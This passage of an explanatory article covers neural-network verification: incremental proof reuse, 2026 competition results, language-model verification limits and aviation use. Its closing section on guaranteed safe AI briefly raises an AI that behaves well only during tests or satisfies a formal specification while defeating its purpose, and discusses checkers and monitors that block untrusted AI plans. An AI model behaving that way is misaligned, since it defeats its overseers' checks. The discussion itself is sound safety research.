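The full method kept all 25 properties through every round, with or without old data. Without old data, the final network recognised 64.4% of the 0s, 78.1% of the 1s and over 95% of the 8s and 9s, but none of the digits from 2 to 7. The samples had helped the network retain the 0s and 1s, and it had learned the 8s and 9s from the last round of data, but nothing in that round represented the other six digits.

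A network can therefore keep all its proofs and still be useless for most of its task. Pham and Sun suggest proving new properties for the new digits after each round, so that later rounds would include samples for them too. Keeping some old data helped much more than the certificates did. Without certificates, keeping 20% of the old data gave a final accuracy of 90.1%. All 25 properties were preserved in the last round, although up to three were missing in earlier rounds.

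Old data was less effective on CIFAR-10. After four rounds, ordinary retraining with 20% of the old data kept eight of the 25 properties, at 45.8% accuracy. The full method with the same data kept all 25, at 33.8% accuracy. Each new certificate also adds constraints, and old properties may contradict new data. If the certificates can't be restored or accuracy falls too far, Pham and Sun advise training a new network from scratch.

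### Deciding in advance which weights are safe

A user can work out before retraining how far the weights may move, instead of repairing the network afterward. In the running example, the claim y ≤ 3 holds for every pair of output weights between 0 and 1.5, because the largest output is 2w₁ or 2w₂, neither of which exceeds 3. The user therefore needs no new proof if retraining gives (1.2, 0.9). If it gives (1.8, 1.2), moving the weights to the nearest permitted pair, (1.5, 1.2), restores the property.

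*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and computes bounds on the outputs that weights in those intervals could produce. As long as retraining keeps the weights inside the intervals, the old result remains valid. Wider intervals allow more retraining but give looser bounds, so the user can widen them only as far as the proof still succeeds.

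Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest such region. They call it a *locally invariant domain*. It contains the current weights, and every setting of the weights in it satisfies

expected value of φ ≤ δ,

where φ measures bad performance on the old task, for example the error rate, and δ is the highest acceptable value. After any update, the method moves the weights to a nearby point in the region. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or on the training algorithm, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the data. For several old tasks, the weights have to stay in the region where all their domains overlap.

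If the network is good enough to begin with, the region containing only its current weights qualifies, but it permits no learning. A large region isn't always useful, because it may extend only in directions that don't help with the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use estimates of which weights matter most, or a little data from a planned future task, to choose a better region. An earlier method, InterContiNet, starts with a large box of weights and shrinks it until accuracy on the old task is acceptable, but according to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box can collapse in the process.

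Their guarantee limits only the average error over the old task's data, so unlike a certificate for property 3, it still allows the network to fail on some inputs. The average must be estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

### Reusing the old splits

If retraining moves the weights outside any safe region, the user has to verify the network again. A complete verifier often needs similar splits for the old and new networks.

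*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of splits from the old proof and starts the new verification from its leaves. If the new network has the same architecture, the old tree is a valid starting point for any weights, because its leaves together cover every on-off combination. IVAN computes new bounds for each leaf and splits further where the bounds are too loose, so it remains a complete verifier.

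The earlier proof of y ≤ 2 for the running network had three leaves: first neuron off, only the first neuron on, and both on. The verifier computed bounds five times to find them, including twice for parts it then had to split. Suppose retraining changes the output weights to (1, 0.9). The bounds for the three old leaves are now 1.8, 2 and 2, so three calculations prove the property.

A tree with s splits has 2s + 1 nodes and s + 1 leaves, so starting from the leaves saves at most a little under half of the bound calculations. To save more, IVAN also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds in the old proof, and keeps only one of the two subtrees below each removed split. The smaller tree still covers every case. When IVAN has to make new splits, it gives priority to neurons that worked well before.

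In Ugare and colleagues' example, verification takes nine bound calculations from scratch, five when it starts from the old leaves, and three when it starts from the pruned tree. On real networks, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as ordinary verification for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu networks. The largest speed-up was 43 times.

These gains require that the old and new networks behave similarly, as they do after light fine-tuning or quantisation (rounding the weights). Ugare and colleagues proved that the tree stays the same if the weights change by less than a certain bound, and found that it often stays similar under larger changes. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a related method to a solver for logic and arithmetic. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first searches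 the leaf where it found it. The paper's examples show that a large change to the weights can remove the benefit and even require extra search.

IVAN shows sooner whether retraining has broken a property, but it doesn't prevent retraining from breaking one. Certified continual learning has to run a verifier whenever a certificate fails its check, and a tool like IVAN could speed up that step if the architecture stays the same.

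### Learned conflicts need the same weights

The combinations of splits that the verifier ruled out before retraining cannot simply be reused afterward, because those conclusions depend on the weights. In the original network in the running example, no counterexample to y ≤ 2 has the first neuron off. With the output weights (1, 1.25), however, the input (0.9, −1) switches the first neuron off and gives y = 2.375. A verifier that reused the old conclusion would miss this counterexample.

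*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that reusing conflicts is sound if the network is unchanged and the new question covers no additional inputs and counts no additional outputs as violations. For example, a conflict found for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel still applies for changes of up to 0.05.

They added the method to Marabou and tested it on series of related questions. For each of 1,000 MNIST images, they measured how far the image can change before the network's label for it changes. The original tool took an average of 315.6 seconds per image and finished 160 images within the time limit. With reuse, it took an average of 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and finished 185.

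A second test used 491 questions from a loop that repeatedly trained and verified a Lyapunov function for a spacecraft controller. Reusing conflicts made verification 1.92 times as fast. The tool shared conflicts only among the parts it had split each question into, so this approach can speed up each verification during retraining but can't carry conflicts from one version of the network to the next.

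### Sharing proofs through templates

Incomplete verifiers, which have no tree of splits, can instead reuse the bounds they compute at each layer. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) stores some of these bounds as *templates*. A template is a set of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has proved that the remaining layers satisfy the postcondition. For the next query, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If they lie inside the template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the rest of the network.

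For the running network and the claim y ≤ 2, one template restricts both hidden neurons to [0, 1]. Inputs with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 0.5 give h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], so the template covers them. Up to 95% of the questions in the 2021 experiments matched a template.

In 2022, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic extended the method to slightly altered networks, such as quantised versions of the original, by transforming the templates for each new network. A template depends only on the layers after it, so it stays valid if retraining changes only earlier layers. The verifier still has to compute new bounds up to the template's layer. If later layers change, the verifier has to prove the template again, but it can then reuse that proof for many queries.

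Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates save time. For a network with L layers and a template after layer k, they estimate

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

Here ρ is the share of questions that match a template, and c is the time spent building and comparing templates, as a fraction of the ordinary verification time. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template comes after the second, and c is 0.1. If 80% of the questions match, verification is about 1.9 times as fast. If none match, it is about 9% slower. Placing the template after a later layer usually produces more matches but leaves less of the network to skip.

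The number of matches depends on the unstable neurons. A template must contain the bounds for every question it covers, so any neuron that is unstable in one of those questions is also unstable in the template. If different questions make different neurons unstable, a template covering them all will have many unstable neurons, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that networks with certified training generally had more matches than those with ordinary or adversarial training.

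An existing template method was tested on 750,000 questions per network, each about whether changes to a certain group of pixels can alter the label. Where templates worked, they made verification 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast. Elsewhere, they made it 1% to 14% slower. FastCert, a tool from the same study, first tries templates on 200 sample questions per image, then decides which layers to use, if any. It was 1.13 times as fast as the existing method on average, and when templates didn't help, it slowed verification by only 1.6% on average.

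These measurements come from unchanged networks and from sets of questions about one image at a time. After retraining, the verifier must also re-prove every template whose later layers have changed. This increases c, so sharing saves time on a retrained network only with more matches or more questions per template.

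## Which networks and properties can be verified in 2026?

The broadest evidence on what verifiers can do comes from the field's yearly competition, whose organisers run every tool on the same tasks. Each task consists of one network, one property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools took part in 2026. The main track, called the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks on 467 networks.

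### The 2026 results

Each team picks one of three rented machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with more processor cores, and supplies its own settings for each benchmark. The organisers scale the points on every benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counts as much as one with 1,080. The highest possible total is 2,400.

The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a baseline that finished ninth.

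| Tool | Score | Tasks solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had the best result, or shared it, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. But its 94% doesn't mean that it could settle 94% of the questions an engineer might ask. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and teams with a tool in the competition proposed at least 13 of the 24. The developers of α,β-CROWN alone proposed seven. Almost a third of the tasks also come from one benchmark of very small networks, safeNLP. Without it, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the tasks and SuperSimple 32%.

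Other choices make the tasks harder than average. For three of the image benchmarks, the designers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so a user who picked images at random would probably be able to verify a larger share of them on the same networks.

### A verifier written by an AI agent, and a deliberately simple one

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck in two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines known methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. Wehbe and Bak think its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver may be new.

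The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, which finished within 3% of a verifier that several universities have developed for years. The agent had expert supervision from Bak, who had already built the verifier nnenum and helps organise the competition. Building a verifier also suits a coding agent, because it can test its code against published results for thousands of tasks from earlier competitions. The result is good evidence that building a competitive verifier now takes much less labour, but weaker evidence that the code is sound.

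Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple to find out how much the simplest methods can do. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits a task into cases. It ran on the machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. So a standard attack can refute most of the false properties, but proving most of the true ones requires splitting or tighter bounds. On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 tasks, so that benchmark no longer separates good verifiers from basic ones.

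### How much changed in a year?

The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues covers many of the same benchmarks. Total scores are not comparable because the regular track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025, but some individual benchmarks have the same number of tasks in both years. For those benchmarks, the table shows how many tasks α,β-CROWN solved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
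| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 175 | 177 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 123 |
| Object detection | 72 | 61 | 66 |
| Power grid | 69 | 63 | 68 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 43 | 36 |

The largest gain, on CIFAR-100, may not come from a better verifier. Many benchmarks draw their images at random, so the tasks can change from year to year. NeuralSAT solved 112 CIFAR-100 tasks in 2025 and 137 in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. If the version numbers are right, the 2026 tasks were probably easier or the conditions more favourable. On TinyImageNet, the number of tasks NeuralSAT solved fell from 153 to 136.

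Hardware also affects the results. PyRAT went from 40 to 163 solved tasks on a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, but it ran without a GPU the first time and with one the second. The two reports show no clear advance by the leading tool on vision transformers, and it had little room to improve on ACAS Xu.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. Parameters are the weights and constants that training adjusts, and people often use their number to describe a network's size.

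| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,047 of 1,080 |
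| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

PyRAT proved most of the properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties in the drone benchmark, whose network has 275. It settled eight other drone properties by finding counterexamples. The drone properties cover whole regions of possible flight states, while the VGG-16 properties cover changes to single photographs, in some cases to only one pixel.

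The running network shows why the size of the input set matters so much. On the full square, both hidden neurons are unstable, and linear bounds give y ≤ 3, although the true maximum is 2. If x₁ is restricted to [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ to [−0.1, 0.1], both pre-activations are at least 0.3, so both neurons are stable and the verifier gets the exact maximum, 1.2, without splitting. A network with millions of neurons can be just as easy to verify if nearly all of them are stable on the chosen inputs.

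Training can also matter more than size. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, networks with the same architecture ranged from provably robust on most test images to provably robust on almost none, depending on the training method.

Parameter counts are also not comparable across benchmarks. The lattice networks are built from many small linear functions, and their matrices contain mostly zeros. They have only two inputs, and even SobolBox, which relies on sampling, solved all 32 tasks correctly. A claim that a tool "scales to 100 million parameters" is therefore incomplete without the property, the size of the input set and the share of tasks that the tool solved.

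### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size. Their attention layers calculate how strongly one part of the input should influence another by multiplying numbers that each depend on the input.

Suppose a layer computes x times x, with x between −1 and 1. Interval analysis treats the two factors as unrelated and gives the range [−1, 1], although a square is never negative. Linear bounds are tighter, but for a product pq they can still be off by up to a quarter of the product of the widths of p's and q's ranges. Halving both ranges divides this error by four, but repeated halving never removes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split.

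The competition's two vision transformers are therefore tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The networks classify small CIFAR-10 photographs with about 60% accuracy. Verifiers have 100 seconds to check local robustness to changes of 1/255.

α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. ACT reported a proof for all 200, which would be a large advance, but there is reason for caution. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with counterexamples, and they warn that their benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples on two other benchmarks. Until someone checks its proofs, 123 is the safer figure.

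### Language: what safeNLP proves

The safeNLP benchmark is the competition's main language test, and its results are easy to overstate. It uses one data set of questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human and another of medical questions. The first data set matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. A network that reliably recognises the question could trigger a fixed, honest answer.

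The designers build each property in four steps:

- Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot.
- Make variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
- Use another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every variant into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. In the benchmark, each list has 30 numbers.
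- Draw the smallest box that contains all these lists, and require the classifier to give the right label everywhere in the box.

The verifier analyses only the final classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and about 4,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT. If Sentence-BERT maps a user's phrasing of the question to a point outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply.

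The box can also be too large, because it contains combinations of numbers that no sentence produces and perhaps some that belong to sentences with a different meaning. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The 61% failure rate therefore doesn't show that users could fool the classifier that often.

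### Language: attempts on GPT-2

Work on models that generate text is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, a text generator with 124 million. For GPT-2, it examines whether the model still predicts the same next token (a word or piece of a word) when the embeddings of its input change slightly. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many for the method to compute how each token's score depends on the input.

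The method uses the model's slopes to approximate it near a given input, encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, and widens the result by a safety factor. Random samples and attacks exposed some unsound results when the factor was 1.5, but none in 450 tests (150 on GPT-2) when it was 2. With the larger factor, the method could verify 40% of cases at a perturbation size of 0.002, down from 54%.

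These tests support using the method to estimate robustness, but they don't prove robustness, because a factor that has passed 450 tests could still fail the next one. A proof would need a bound on the approximation error that holds for every input in the neighbourhood.

Other researchers are working on the missing bounds and the memory they require. In September 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT published ZonoGPT, an abstract domain they present as a step towards verifying large GPT models. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, from June 2026, divides the verifier's work among several GPUs because a large model's bounds don't fit in one GPU's memory.

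Even a sound and fast verification method would not settle which properties of a language model to prove. A guarantee that tiny changes to the embeddings won't change the next token covers only one prediction for one text. It doesn't cover rewordings of that text, and the original token may already be the start of a harmful or false answer.

### Where do properties come from?

The best properties come from knowledge that exists independently of the network. This is most common for controllers and other networks with a few meaningful inputs:

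- The ACAS Xu properties come from knowledge of how aircraft should avoid each other.
- In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run the generators. Engineers already know the limits on power lines and voltages, and that the power entering each point of the grid must equal the power leaving it.
- In a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, a safe state must never lead to an unsafe one. The property covers the whole range of states that the designers consider, with two to six inputs.
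- A network that predicts where a database stores a record must not be wrong by more than a stated distance, or the database will search in the wrong place.

α,β-CROWN solved all the tasks in three of these four benchmarks and 68 of the 69 power-grid tasks. These are also the cases where a proof is most informative, because the property describes something that the user actually needs.

Such knowledge is seldom available for images. The benchmarks for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, VGG-16 and the vision transformers all test robustness around chosen photographs. The object-detection benchmark uses a variant that requires the network to keep marking the same object with at least one box after small changes to the image. A network could meet this requirement and still report several objects that aren't there.

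Researchers often limit the size of the permitted change to suit what the verifier can handle. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests a more natural property than most because it moves the camera instead of altering each pixel separately. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 tasks, but this is little evidence of how the networks would perform as a robot drives across a room.

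Larger changes to an image can make the property false. The traffic-sign benchmark allows changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the remaining nine.

### Writing the property down

Engineers may know what they want to prove but be unable to express it in a form that verifiers accept. Until 2026, the competition used version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, a format for properties that could not express general linear constraints or link several runs of a network. Each team also had to write its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the format.

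Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. In a benchmark about aircraft taxiing, the permitted output depends on the input, so the designers added connections that copy the input to the output and a layer that compares the two. In the power-grid benchmark, they built the physical equations, including sines and cosines, into the network. A mistake in these extra layers would make the verifier prove the wrong property, and its answer would not reveal the mistake.

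*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the new version of the format exact rules for what a file may contain and what it means. The network itself comes in a separate file in the ONNX format, whose definition is informal and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define a *network theory*, a short list of what any network format must provide, such as its types of numbers and the function that each network computes. The meaning of a property then no longer depends on a particular version of ONNX.

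Every benchmark in the regular track had a version in the new format, and the organisers hope to use only that format in 2027. The format also allowed new kinds of tasks in the competition's smaller extended track. One benchmark in that track tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that changing an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. All 50 of its monotonicity claims were false. As with property 2 in the original study, someone who knows the aircraft system would have to decide whether the networks or the claims are at fault.

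A better format removes errors of expression, but it can't supply the knowledge that perception tasks lack.

### Using another network as the specification

If nobody can define a property of images by hand, a second network can supply part of the definition. For example, Cheng and colleagues trained a small network to recognise right-hand bends. Several of the competition's benchmarks use the same idea.

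In one of them, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to match the requested distance. The two networks joined together have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. This avoids the thousands of pixel inputs that make image networks hard to verify.

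α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. A counterexample shows that the networks disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. They could also agree on a wrong answer, in which case the proof would succeed.

In the taxiing benchmark, a generator feeds images to a controller that steers an aircraft by camera. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks. Their proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges. They also cover real camera images only if the generator is good enough, which only tests can establish.

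The drone benchmark has a similar limit because it replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The proof of stability therefore applies to the approximate drone, and extending it to the real one would require a bound on the difference between the two.

### Use in aviation

Aviation has a reason to use these methods because certification authorities must approve manufacturers' safety-critical functions. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins also contributed a realistic test case to the competition, a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of at fixed intervals.

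The benchmark has three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Collins defined three kinds of property:

- Robustness: errors of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of the inputs must not change the estimate too much.
- Monotonicity: if the readings shift by 5% to 20% in a direction that indicates more or less wear, the estimate must change accordingly.
- If-then rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

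The monotonicity properties and if-then rules are more informative than robustness alone, because they express what engineers know about wear. Six tools solved all 62 tasks in 2025, and seven did in 2026. In 2026, 45 of the tasks ended in a proof and 17 in a counterexample.

For networks of this size, the verifier is no longer the main obstacle. A manufacturer still has to justify the properties, show that they cover the intended use, and account for the onboard computer's rounding errors. But for a larger Collins network in the extended track, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, tools found counterexamples to all six properties in both years.

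These benchmarks are evidence that industry is interested in verification and that the methods are technically ready for small networks, but not that an authority has approved an aircraft function based on such a proof.

### Could proofs make advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want to use formal proofs for AI systems far more capable than these networks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

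- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm. The proof also doesn't have to cover every weight of a large model, because an untrusted AI system could propose a plan or write a program, and a separate checker could block anything without a valid proof. The small size of the competition's networks is therefore not a decisive objection to the proposal.

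Its supporters argue that tests can't rule out rare failures, and that a capable system might behave well only during tests. They also expect AI to do much of the work of building models and finding proofs. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that found a proof, because a small program can check the proof, as with Marabou's proofs.

Critics mostly accept the mathematics and doubt the other two parts. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof gives strong guarantees about symbols and much weaker ones about the physical world. A useful proof about a new pathogen or the manipulation of the public would need a model of the human body or of society, and no such model is close to complete. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the current state of the world accurately enough to apply it. Dickson also doubts that AI will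 remove these obstacles in time.

Writing the specification is just as difficult. "Do not harm people" has no agreed mathematical form, and a capable system could satisfy a formula while defeating its purpose. A narrower rule, such as a limit on a machine's speed, is easy to state but leaves out most of the harms the proposal is meant to prevent.

Supporters reply that the guarantee does not require a complete model. A cautious model can allow for many possible outcomes, as an abstraction does for a network, and reject any plan that could be harmful in one of them. As in verification, if the model allows for too many outcomes, the checker will reject safe plans along with dangerous ones, and users will be tempted to switch the checker off.

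Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, and his colleagues put forward a related idea in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. It could estimate how likely another system's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Using a probability estimate instead of a proof makes uncertainty about the world easier to express, but the estimate is only as reliable as the trained system that produces it.

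In 2026, Vibecheck made it more plausible that AI can take over much of the engineering, as the supporters expect, but the competition also supported the critics' concern about specifications. Proofs are now routine for some small controllers whose requirements engineers can write down, while for images and language most proved properties still concern small changes to example inputs. Faster verifiers can cover larger changes, but they can't determine which behaviour would be safe outside the range they cover.
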